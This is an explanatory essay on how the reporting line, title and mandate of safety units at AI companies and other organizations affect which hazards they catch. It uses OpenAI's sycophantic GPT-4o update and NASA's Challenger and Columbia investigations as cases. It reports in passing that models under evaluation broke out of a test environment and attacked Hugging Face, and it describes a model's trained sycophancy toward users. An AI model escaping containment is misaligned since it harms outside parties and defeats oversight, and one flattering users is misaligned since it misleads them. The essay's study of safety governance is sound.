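# How the mandate and placement of AI lab safety teams shape which risks they address

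## What a safety team's placement, title and mandate are

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Each employs people to keep its models from doing harm. Alignment researchers study how to train a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards engineers build filters and monitors that catch misuse. Security staff protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and policy staff write rules for users and deal with governments. All three also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability. A framework's tracked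 categories are the types of risk it commits the company to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities and AI self-improvement.

A safety unit is any team or office assigned to find or reduce the risk of harm from what its organization makes or does. An AI company can put one inside research, in product or policy, or under the chief executive or the board, and can give it a long or short list of risks to address. These decisions may affect which hazards the unit finds and whether it finds them in time to change the model, though outsiders mostly see them as names on an organization chart.

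### One hazard found at three points

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user by flattering them, agreeing with bad ideas, or feeding their anger or doubt. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update became sycophantic and who had a chance to catch the problem.

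OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having the model write responses, scoring them with reward signals and adjusting the model toward whatever scores well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If a team inside research had noticed the problem during training, it could have reweighted the signals or dropped the new one before the sycophantic model reached users.

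If a testing team makes the discovery a week before release, the model is already finished. The team can argue for a delay, a smaller release or keeping the old model. It can also ask for retraining, but that would mean missing the launch date. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where some expert testers said a model felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests generally looked good, and a small trial group of users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

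A monitoring team that finds a fault after release has fewer ways to fix it. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. The prompt change could only reduce the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), said that changing a setting does not remove sycophancy that training has put into the weights. The rollback worked because OpenAI had an older, better model to restore, but it could not undo the conversations that people had already had. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the service's weekly users at 500 million.

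### Design stage, release gate, response stage

At the design stage, a company can remove a hazard by changing what it builds. For an AI model, that means changing the data, training method or product features. At the release gate, the company tests the finished product and approves, limits or refuses its release. At the response stage, after release, staff monitor, investigate and contain harm.

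Writers on safety often praise "upstream" work, but the term is ambiguous unless they name the stage that the work precedes. A team that only tests finished models works upstream of release, so a company can fairly say that it acts before the public is exposed. But the team also works downstream of design, because the engineers have already chosen the data and the training method by the time testing begins.

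A test does not remove a hazard by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frontier safety frameworks as commonly requiring a capability test, then safeguards, then a second assessment to check the remaining risk. A company can respond to a bad result by retraining the model on different data, which returns it to the design stage, or by adding a content filter without changing the model.

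The design stage can end sooner than people expect. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced a harmless habit in its models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 on. A safety researcher asked for a check on the two words in November 2025. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor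 did. For Codex, the company's coding tool, staff resorted to a written instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

A model can also do harm before its release, so a check at release can come too late. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point to misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems as risks at this stage. In 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

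### How strong a remedy is

Remedies differ in strength as well as in timing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system, ranks them by strength in its "action hierarchy". The VA's National Center for Patient Safety developed the ranking in 2001, modeling it on the "hierarchy of controls" that other industries had long used to protect workers, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*. Strong actions change equipment, buildings or processes so that safety depends less on people remembering what to do. Weak actions, such as training, warnings and new policies, depend heavily on memory. Checklists, computer alerts and extra staff are of intermediate strength.

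The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* gives a remedy of each strength for one example case. In that case, a hospital sends a patient home, and her own doctor never learns the result of her chest X-ray. A year later she returns with advanced lung cancer.

- **Weak:** the hospital updates its policy on communicating test results.
- **Medium** (the VA's word is "intermediate"): staff tell every patient who has a chest X-ray, in a standard way, that follow-up matters and whom to contact if nobody reaches them.
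- **Strong:** the discharge papers automatically carry the result to the patient's doctor, flag it, and require an acknowledgment.

According to the institute's guidance, weak actions are often necessary but unlikely to produce lasting improvement on their own, so each review should identify at least one strong or medium action.

The ranking is a prediction about which measures will work. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) applied an adapted version to 300 Australian investigations and rated most of their recommendations medium or weak. The paper describes strong recommendations as "more likely" to be effective and sustainable, but also notes that little evidence links healthcare incident investigations, by any method, to reductions in patient harm. A count of strong measures is therefore a reasonable sign of serious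 safety work, but it doesn't measure harm avoided.

The VA designed its categories for hospitals, so the AI examples here are only illustrative. A strong measure against sycophancy would be to remove from training the reward signal that favors flattery. A medium one would be an automated sycophancy test that every new version must pass before launch. A weak one would be a line in the system prompt asking the model not to flatter, which works only to the extent that the model follows it. A late measure can still be strong, such as withdrawing a model, and an early one can be weak, such as a memo urging the training staff to watch out for flattery.

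### Four things that can change separately

A unit's *reporting line* is the chain of managers it answers to, including whoever sets its budget, pay and promotions. Its *title* is what the company calls the unit or its head. Its *mandate* is the set of risks the company assigns to it and its powers over them: to advise, to require changes or to block. Its *placement* is its reporting line plus its closeness to the people who design the product, which rarely shows on an organization chart.

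Professional auditors also distinguish between mandate, placement and title. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines an audit function's mandate as its authority, role and responsibilities. The charter that sets up the function lists its mandate, organizational position and reporting relationships separately, and the chief auditor's job title may vary between organizations.

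A company might have a ten-person "Model Risk" team under its head of research. The team would test for biological and cyber capabilities and could advise against a launch.

- In January the company renames it "Safety and Preparedness". Only the title has changed.
- In March the team starts answering to the general counsel, with the same desks, meetings and tests. The reporting line has changed, and with it one half of placement.
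- In June the chief executive adds emotional dependence to the team's list of risks and lets it block a launch. That is a new mandate.
- In September the research department stops inviting the team to its training-plan meetings. Name, boss and mandate are all as they were, and the team has lost most of its access to the design stage.

A journalist with the organization chart would catch January and March.

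Some real cases isolate placement, title or mandate fairly well. Before the sycophancy episode, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Afterward OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking too. This widened the mandate of the launch review, and OpenAI's announcement mentioned no change in who reported to whom. Mandates also differ in the power they give. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders from several departments, but its mandate is only to advise. It recommends safeguards for the most capable models, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions, according to the framework text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

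An embedded unit sits inside the department that does the design work and shares its managers. A separate unit has managers who do not answer to the department it checks. Internal audit is a standard example of a separate unit. Schuett (2023) proposes one for AI companies in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explaining that internal audit is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Schuett adds that senior management can still capture it, so the formal reporting line may not show who controls the team. Reporting to the board also does not determine the team's mandate. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels that such auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights), and the governance above it, including release gates and the board's own oversight. An audit team confined to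 governance might never examine a model's behavior, even if it reported to the board every month.

Companies often change several features of a safety team at once. In 2026, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It then divided its catastrophic-risk work by subject among existing teams, but denies the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that it disbanded the team responsible.

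### Why a correlation can mislead

Comparing companies that place their safety teams high in the organization with those that place them low does not show whether moving a team would, by itself, change which risks a company addresses or at what stage. Companies that put safety near the top may also have leaders who care more about it, more money, or a better culture, meaning what staff expect to happen when they raise a problem.

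A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose fifty of a hundred companies have committed leaders, and forty of those fifty put the safety unit directly under the chief executive. Ten of the other fifty do the same. Companies with committed leaders fix 60% of their known hazards at the design stage and the rest fix 20%, regardless of where the unit sits. The fifty companies whose unit is directly under the chief executive then fix 52% on average and the other fifty fix 28%, a 24-point gap even though placement has no effect.

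In *Where should patient safety be installed?*, a commentary on hospitals, Sine and Paull (2017) argue that organizational structure influences which safety goals an institution puts first. They also suggest that how an organization defines patient safety affects where it places the unit responsible for it. If so, a hospital that sees safety as a legal matter may put the unit near its lawyers, and the unit's later interest in liability would be weak evidence that its placement caused that interest.

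The VA National Center for Patient Safety lists "tangible involvement and action by leadership" among its stronger actions, along with engineering controls and changes to buildings. A study that scores hospitals by their share of strong actions is therefore partly measuring leadership involvement, so crediting the result to the organization chart would be circular.

Comparing one organization before and after it moves its safety unit removes some of these differences, provided that the leaders stay. An accident that leads a board to move the unit can also lead it to replace the chief executive. An experiment that assigns reporting lines at random separates their effect from those of culture and leadership, but in a setting far simpler than a company with a product to ship.

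## Theories of why placement should matter

Sociologists, safety engineers and governance researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a safety unit's placement could affect its work, mostly by reasoning from warships, airliners, spacecraft, refineries and banks. They agree that an isolated unit without power will change little, but some would place the unit among the designers, while others would put it outside the authority of the designers' managers.

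### Specialists whom designers can ignore

Human factors engineers study what people can see, reach, remember and endure so that designers can build machines people can operate without mistakes. *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote for the US Navy's research office, proposes an explanation for why designers so often ignored these engineers. An article version followed in 1983.

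Perrow's explanation begins with senior managers, who decide what earns a promotion or a contract. In the organizations he had in mind, they rewarded speed, power and the newest equipment, and designers responded to those rewards. When a control panel was confusing, its operators suffered fatigue and accidents, while the designer probably never heard about it. Managers heard little about such problems, perhaps only after awarding the next contract, and operators' complaints sounded self-serving to everyone else. Human factors engineers could have told the designers, but the designs stayed the same because these engineers were few and controlled little money, and colleagues saw them as defenders of the operators, whom the organization already blamed for accidents.

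Perrow's worst example came from the Navy, which gave about 100 ships a steam system that doubled the pressure to 1,200 pounds per square inch. No human factors engineer took part in the design. Crews had to work with mislabeled valves and with controls they could reach only with a ladder and a flashlight. In five years the ships had 37 serious boiler explosions. An admiral later agreed to "recommend" that the designers of the next fleet consider using the Navy's human factors group, which could spare eight people for a purchase worth several billion dollars.

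Boeing did much better. A sizable human factors team worked with the flight-deck designers from the start of the 757 and 767 programs, and Perrow's contacts there thought it had a considerable effect. Even so, a navigation radio for the 767 reached nearly final form with knobs that were very hard to turn. A human factors engineer pointed this out, and the designers rejected the argument. They also rejected the engineer's evidence that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn one of the knobs. They gave in after a formal presentation compared the force required with that of knobs on three older Boeing jets. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, and an informal estimate put the cost at half a million dollars.

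The knob story is relevant to which risks a unit addresses, as well as to how much influence it has. The engineer won by quantifying a complaint. Perrow observes that human factors engineers, who work beside a quantitative profession, feel pressure to emphasize whatever they can quantify, although much of what concerns them is hard to measure. A weak unit would therefore come to focus more on measurable hazards. In an AI company, the same pressure would favor a risk with a test score over a tester's remark that a model feels slightly off. OpenAI overrode remarks of this sort before its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

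Perrow's remedies address both the placement and the power of human factors specialists. Perrow recommends that managers seat the specialists near the designers, send promising designers to work in the human factors group for a time, and require a specialist's signature on relevant designs. Perrow would keep the specialists in a group of roughly seven or more for protection, rather than assign them singly to design teams. The group would have links to accounting and research as well as to design.

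Perrow thought airliner makers took human factors more seriously than the Navy did because airlines could buy other aircraft, crashes drew public investigations, and a strong pilots' union contested findings of pilot error. If he was right, a company that moves its safety unit closer to the designers but still rewards the designers only for speed should expect little change. Perrow acknowledged that "most of this is conjecture" and that he knew of no systematic data or even good case studies.

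### Designing for safety or checking afterward

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics, reaches a similar conclusion in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Nearly everyone developing a system concentrates on what it is supposed to do, so someone has to consider what it must not do, starting before the design is settled, because many hazards arise from how the parts interact. Her example is the American missile program of the early 1950s, which made safety everyone's responsibility and assigned it to nobody in particular. Many incidents followed, particularly at the interfaces between subsystems.

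Companies can also err in the other direction by giving safety to a group outside the design work. Leveson calls the quality assurance department, which checks whether finished work meets its requirements, "the worst place for it". Engineers come to expect safety staff to turn up after the design is done. Assurance departments also tend to have low prestige, so their objections carry little weight. A safety unit there would spend its time reviewing documents and recording exceptions, and would seldom remove a hazard by changing the design. In a 2013 email to a system safety mailing list, Leveson wrote that "the goal of safety engineering is to design safe systems" and complained about colleagues who thought their job was to prove a design safe.

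Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld (2004) write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that system safety needs independence from project management "(but not engineering)". Project managers answer for cost and schedule. If they also pay for safety work from the project's budget, as NASA's did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, they decide how much safety work to fund while under pressure to meet a deadline. A safety unit with its own budget inside an engineering department avoids that problem and still works alongside the designers.

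Leveson's distinction between engineering and project management may be hard to apply at an AI company. If one research leader chooses the training method and also answers for the release date, a safety unit under that leader is both close to engineering and dependent on project management. Under Leveson's theory, the first is a reason for the placement and the second is a reason against it.

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight and able to surface, shows how an organization can divide these roles. The Navy created it after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. A program manager may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has found acceptable. A compliance office, equal in standing to both, checks the evidence. So engineers set the safety requirements, and separate staff check compliance. One of the program's own lessons is that nobody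 can "audit in" requirements afterward.

SUBSAFE's mandate is narrow, which may help explain its success. In 2005 the submarine *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain, killing one crew member and injuring several others. Those who run SUBSAFE count the event as a success because the hull did not flood and the ship surfaced and got home under its own power. They are right by the terms of the mandate, which does not cover preventing collisions.

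### Independence costs information

David Woods, a safety researcher who helped to found the field of resilience engineering, had advised the board that investigated the Columbia accident. Congressional staff members, who were reviewing NASA's plans for its safety office, then asked Woods how one designs a safety organization. Woods (2006), in *How to design a safety organization*, admits that the question came as a complete surprise, and answers it with four requirements. A safety organization should be:

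- *independent* enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk;
- *involved* in everyday decisions, such as who may depart from a technical standard and whether a system is ready to operate;
- *informed* about how work is really done and how it is changing;
- *informative*, meaning that it uses what it knows to change how managers see their risks and where they spend money.

Woods adds that the requirements conflict. The strongest conflict is between independence and involvement, because a unit learns about problems by taking part in the work. People more readily tell it things, show it early versions and invite it to meetings where nothing is settled if they find it useful and do not fear it. Each time the unit holds up a project, it gives them a reason not to invite it again. Woods writes that managers end up shunting the unit aside and keeping it "busy tabulating irrelevant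 counts". The unit can keep its access by objecting less, but it then loses the independence that made the access useful. Leveson describes the same two failures in oversight, where a reviewer can get "into bed" with a project or back off so far that it no longer understands the project.

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a unit prevents a hazard only if it learns of the hazard in time and then presses its objection. An embedded unit might learn of 80% of hazards and object to 30% of those, preventing 24% overall. A separate unit might learn of 30% and object to 80% of those, which also prevents 24%. A mixed arrangement that achieved 60% on both would prevent 36%, but one that achieved 40% on both would prevent only 16%, less than either extreme. A mixed arrangement is therefore not automatically the safest choice. Whether it is safer depends on how steep the tradeoff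 is, which Woods does not estimate.

Woods proposes easing the conflict by giving the safety unit its own money and authority. Its funds should not pass through headquarters, and someone outside the normal chain of command should select its leaders and hold them to account. It should also control some routine decisions, such as technical standards, so that line managers cannot stop including it. Finally, it should have resources to help projects, since a unit that can pay for a fix is more welcome. Woods uses the phrase "cold water and an empty gun" for the usual predicament, in which safety staff stop a project by raising a doubt but have nothing to offer when its managers ask how to fix the problem within their limits.

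The theory also predicts that a safety unit's influence will change over time even if the organization chart stays the same. After an accident, the unit is bold and managers listen. As memory of the accident fades and deadline pressure grows, managers listen less, until the next accident. If a company reorganizes after an accident, someone comparing its safety work shortly before and shortly after the reorganization could mistake this cycle for an effect of the reorganization.

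Woods and Leveson would also disagree about what the unit should do. According to *Safe by design?* (2020), a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, Leveson thinks a system that depends on people adapting to the unexpected has a badly controlled hazard, while resilience engineers think such dependence is unavoidable. Leveson's unit would therefore spend its time on design requirements, and Woods's would watch how the organization operates and look for places where it has moved closer to failure than it realizes. One of Woods's examples of a good investment is a new program for training and rehearsing responses to anomalies, although the hospital action hierarchy ranks training among the weak measures.

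### Out of the local manager's reach

Perrow and Leveson worry mainly about safety staff who are too far from the work, while Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, worries about staff who are too close to whoever profits from it. The oil company BP is a leading case for his argument, especially the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

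BP ran its refineries as largely self-governing businesses. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, the site's process safety manager, whose field was preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, had no reporting link to the corporate vice president for health, safety and environment. That vice president's staff wrote standards for all of BP's sites but had no part in ensuring compliance, which each site managed itself. A specialist who thought the refinery was dangerous could raise the concern only with the people running it.

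Generalizing from such cases, Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* that profit and production take precedence when a company leaves risk decisions to its business units, because the managers who would pay for safety measures would see their own results suffer. Central control gives the decision to someone who has less to lose by spending the money. Hopkins thinks attitudes follow from structure, and so has little faith in campaigns to win workers' hearts and minds. In a working paper quoted in *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), Hopkins calls changing how people think "nigh impossible", whereas a company can set up a structure that monitors whether people follow procedures. Hopkins, quoted in a Safety Solutions article, proposes that the top of that structure be a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose safe practices on the rest of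 the company.

This implies that a central safety unit will take up rare and severe hazards that local managers neglect. A refinery manager may well finish a posting without seeing an explosion, so skipping maintenance brings certain savings and only a remote chance of loss. Staff at headquarters oversee many refineries over many years, so an explosion at one of them looks much more likely to them. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo) describes three situations at another oil and gas company in which decentralization contributed to bad outcomes, and proposes a more central and independent safety structure there too.

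However, BP already had a senior safety executive at headquarters, who had no reporting link to the sites and no power to enforce standards. The case therefore supports changing the reporting line and the mandate together, but it cannot show what either change would have done alone. It also fits Woods's warning that a voice at the top can leave a safety organization "quite disconnected from operations". Because the case concerns an existing plant, where the main decisions are about maintenance, staffing and upgrades, it is weaker evidence on whether a central unit would influence the design of something new.

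Woods also doubts that a single central authority should control safety. On this view, safety is like a fishery, where each boat gains by catching a little more but together the boats destroy the stock. The textbook answer is a central authority that limits the catch. Woods cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that central control often works badly and that communities can manage shared resources through several overlapping authorities, with none in sole charge. An AI company following this model might have safety staff in research, a separate review office and a board committee, each able to question the others, though Hopkins would ask which of them could block a decision.

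### Three lines, and a report to the board

The standard way for banks and other large companies to divide risk work is the Three Lines Model, which spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08. It assigns roles by people's relation to the product. Managers who make and sell the product are the first line, and they are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk management, law and compliance are the second line, and they both help and challenge those managers. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

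In theory, placement matters because it affects whether risks are overlooked and whether the board gets reliable information. If a risk is assigned to no one, two teams may each assume the other is handling it. Directors, who mostly work part-time, learn about risk from the executives whose performance they are supposed to judge. An auditor those executives do not control can tell the board how far to trust their reports.

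In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applies the model to AI companies. Research leads and product managers belong to the first line, so they are responsible for design-stage work such as fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen data. Most big technology companies already have a second line, but Schuett observes that its risk teams deal mostly with business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation, and that harm to society is usually not a major concern for them. A company that moved AI safety into its existing risk department without rewriting the department's mandate might therefore get a unit that protects the company rather than society.

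Safety researchers fit awkwardly into this scheme. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work, but rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. He suggests that companies should probably avoid giving them that role. Researchers who change how a model learns are doing first-line work, whatever their team is called, but they are doing second-line work when they object to a colleague's launch. They may also report to the same manager as that colleague.

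The auditors would examine the company's procedures more than the model. In the later paper on internal audit, Schuett suggests that they ask whether the people who built a model are also judging its test results, and whether staff are following the company's frontier safety framework or only treating it as a formality. The temptation to treat it as a formality is strong, because a finding that safeguards are inadequate could force the company into a costly pause. Auditors could also question how the company chooses its tests, which might lead them to consider a hazard that the company does not yet track. Without the power to do this, auditors who check compliance with a framework will mostly find departures from it.

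Schuett lists three limits:

- **Friction.** OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Had an auditor found a serious flaw in the methods, fixing it and repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months. Schuett thinks that such a delay would serve society and perhaps the company too, but staff may still resent it.
- **Capture.** Because senior managers can win informal influence over the auditors, Schuett would add outsiders, such as external auditors and independent testers.
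- **Dependence on able individuals.** An audit is only as good as the auditor, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

Critics of the model, whom Schuett reviews, add that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, which is the information problem that Woods describes. People in other industries often complain that internal audit intervenes too late. Schuett replies that this depends on how a company sets up the function and whom it hires. That is a fair defense of internal audit, but it weakens the model as a theory of placement. If the setup and the people decide the result, an outsider learns rather little from knowing that a unit reports to the board. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, although three-quarters of the internal auditors in a 2015 international survey said their organizations followed it.

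### When the definition comes first

In all of these theories, placement helps cause the unit's behavior. But Sine and Paull, in the commentary on hospitals mentioned earlier, point out that how an organization defines patient safety also affects where it puts the unit.

If a hospital put its safety unit near the lawyers because its leaders see safety as a legal matter, moving the unit to the chief medical officer might change little unless the leaders also saw safety differently. The same people would probably keep doing much the same work.

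In an AI company, too, leaders could define safety before deciding where to put the safety team. If they think of safety as stopping criminals from misusing a model, they have reason to put the team near security or policy. If they fear that a model will pursue goals its developers did not intend, research is the natural place for it. Either way, the team's risks would match its placement because both would follow from the leaders' definition.

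The two directions of influence can also reinforce each other. If a company places a safety unit under its lawyers because of how it defines the unit's risks, that definition may become more fixed once the lawyers hire the unit's staff and set its budget. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases in which a company changes only the unit's boss or only its written list of risks.

### What the theories predict for three placements

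None of these writers discusses every place an AI company might put a safety unit, so some predictions extend their arguments slightly, most of all for a unit in policy or legal affairs. Such a unit has little daily contact with the people who train models, so under Perrow's theory it would have hardly any influence on design. It is good at writing rules and keeping records, but Leveson warns that lawyers can lead a company to build paper trails in place of good engineering, and that some companies even avoid standard safety practices because their lawyers think this will protect them in court. Schuett is more favorable to legal staff, who can tell researchers what the law requires before they build something.

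The theories disagree most about embedded safety units. Perrow and Leveson expect a unit that works closely with the designers to get changes made early, while Hopkins expects a manager with production targets to suppress costly changes. Both views could be right, but about different hazards. An embedded unit might readily fix faults that also make the product worse, such as sycophancy that annoys users, but leave alone a profitable feature that harms some users.

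| Placement | Risks the unit would mostly work on | Stage and typical remedy | Where the theories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded unit in research or product | Faults in the model that engineers can measure and that the department also wants to fix | Design stage: changes to data, training or features | Perrow and Leveson expect closeness to change designs; Hopkins expects the shared manager to put production first |
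| Separate unit under the chief executive or board | Rare, severe risks that a department would not pay to prevent; breaches of the company's own rules | Release gate and response stage: delays, refusals, audit findings | Hopkins and Schuett expect independence to make objections possible; Woods expects the unit to lose touch with the work unless it is also involved; Leveson expects it to arrive after the design is fixed |
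| Unit in policy or legal affairs | Misuse, legal liability, regulatory compliance, public criticism | Release gate and response stage: usage rules, warnings, documentation | Schuett sees useful expert advice; Leveson sees a danger of paper trails; Sine and Paull imply that the company's definition of safety put the unit there, so moving it might change little |

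## Accident investigations at NASA

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, because a piece of foam from its fuel tank had broken the heat shield on its left wing during launch. After each accident, official investigators devoted a chapter of their report to NASA's safety staff. NASA had moved its top safety office between the accidents, so the two chapters allow a rough comparison of its safety staff before and after the move.

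### Challenger and the silent safety program

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, published its findings in June 1986. In the chapter "The Silent Safety Program", the commissioners begin by saying they were surprised that witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff. On the night before the launch, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that built them, and nobody thought to invite a safety engineer. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

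Many people at NASA had "safety, reliability and quality assurance" in their job titles. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, their director answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups answered to the supervisors who had to get each shuttle ready to fly. These embedded safety staff therefore shared a boss with the people whose work they checked. The Johnson Space Center in Houston, where the shuttle program's managers worked, had many safety engineers but lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and ran a separate unit at headquarters with a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of the time on shuttle reliability and quality and another spent a tenth, which together made about a third of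 one full-time job.

The joints between the shuttle's booster segments relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one case of gas leaking past a ring in these joints or eroding it. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, they found leaks or erosion on more than half the flights. They studied individual cases, but nobody looked at the trend across them. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that the trend would have been obvious if they had.

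The safety staff also missed a likely cause of the damage to the rings. Technicians checked the joints for leaks with compressed air, and at some point they had doubled the pressure. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, but in 1985 project staff assured Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, that it would reduce the damage. Much of Marshall's paperwork still listed the joint as having a working backup seal more than three years after NASA had formally reclassified it as having none. After one flight that year, the worst erosion in a different booster joint was 0.171 inches deep, against a predicted maximum of 0.070. Marshall then put the next six flights under a "launch constraint", a warning serious enough to justify not launching. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the program managers in Houston, but it told nobody outside the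 center, and the flights went ahead.

The commission concluded that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident, and it listed the reporting lines at Marshall and Kennedy among its findings. It also found that Marshall's safety workforce had shrunk while the number of flights rose. The missing trend analysis may therefore have resulted as much from understaffing as from the reporting lines.

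The chapter describes a change in reporting rules that placement explains poorly. Until 1983, centers such as Marshall had to report all problems and trends involving flight-critical hardware to the program managers. NASA then cut the requirement so that it no longer covered flight safety problems or trends. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, proposed the cut. He later explained that the old rules were not productive now that the shuttle was "operational", meaning that it had finished its test flights. The commission found this hard to understand, but it makes more sense if definitions shape safety work, as Sine and Paull suggest for hospitals. NASA had decided that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, and Raines acted on that. NASA also let its Crew Safety Panel lapse in 1981. The panel had brought engineers, managers and astronauts together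 to look for hazards to the crew, but NASA had expected to need it only during design, development and flight tests.

### A new office without its own money

The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator. The recommendation, as NASA published it with its response, called for the office to have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programs. NASA created the office in July 1986 and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it.

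The office soon began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime, spare-parts shortages, and landing and crew safety systems. It also commissioned NASA's *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), whose companion volume applied the lessons to the space station NASA was then planning. This is some evidence that a safety unit at the top of an organization will look beyond the last failure and try to influence designs early, though any new office might do the same in the months after a disaster.

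According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), even after the reorganization Rodney's office set policy but had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centers, who still got most of their money from the programs they were checking. NASA never centralized the funding, although Congress's auditors objected to the arrangement in 1990 and a review team repeated in 1999 that the safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

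By 2003 the shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one and bought further safety work from the centers as the program's budget allowed. One division chief at Johnson represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at critical points in the safety process, and so had to give an independent assessment of the chief's own activities. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, but safety staff lacked the means to do detailed analyses of their own and had to rely on the program's. The board also found that system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence to affect design, as Leveson would expect of an assurance office.

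NASA had thus changed its top safety office's title and reporting line, but not who paid the people doing the checking or what information they had.

### How the foam strike got past everyone

Foam had been falling off shuttle fuel tanks for 22 years when a piece hit Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how managers came to accept the foam loss. At each step, a unit with a different placement or mandate might have acted.

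1. In October 2002, on a flight called STS-112, foam came off near the struts that held the orbiter to its tank and hit a booster. NASA's problem database included only those strikes that staff had declared "in-flight anomalies", and responsibility for foam shifted from office to office. A unit outside the program with the power to declare anomalies could have insisted that engineers explain the loss and change the tank before another launch.
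2. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers repeated earlier reasons for thinking foam harmless. Nobody challenged them. The chair of Columbia's Mission Management Team later reread the argument and called it "lousy". A safety unit with its own analysts could have done that reading before the launch.
3. At Columbia's own readiness review, nobody mentioned the STS-112 strike. This was the last chance to keep Columbia on the ground, and the headquarters safety office could have used its signature to demand an answer.
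4. Launch video showed foam hitting Columbia. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the orbiter in space, and program managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed to prove it. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the debris was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. The analysts running it were new to the job, and NASA had predicted months earlier that this handover would raise the risk. A unit with authority over the program could have ordered the pictures or called in the experienced analysts.
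5. The engineers gave a 40-minute briefing on their results. By the time the subject reached the Mission Management Team, it was a three-minute item, and the meeting's leader hurried toward the conclusion that there was no safety issue.

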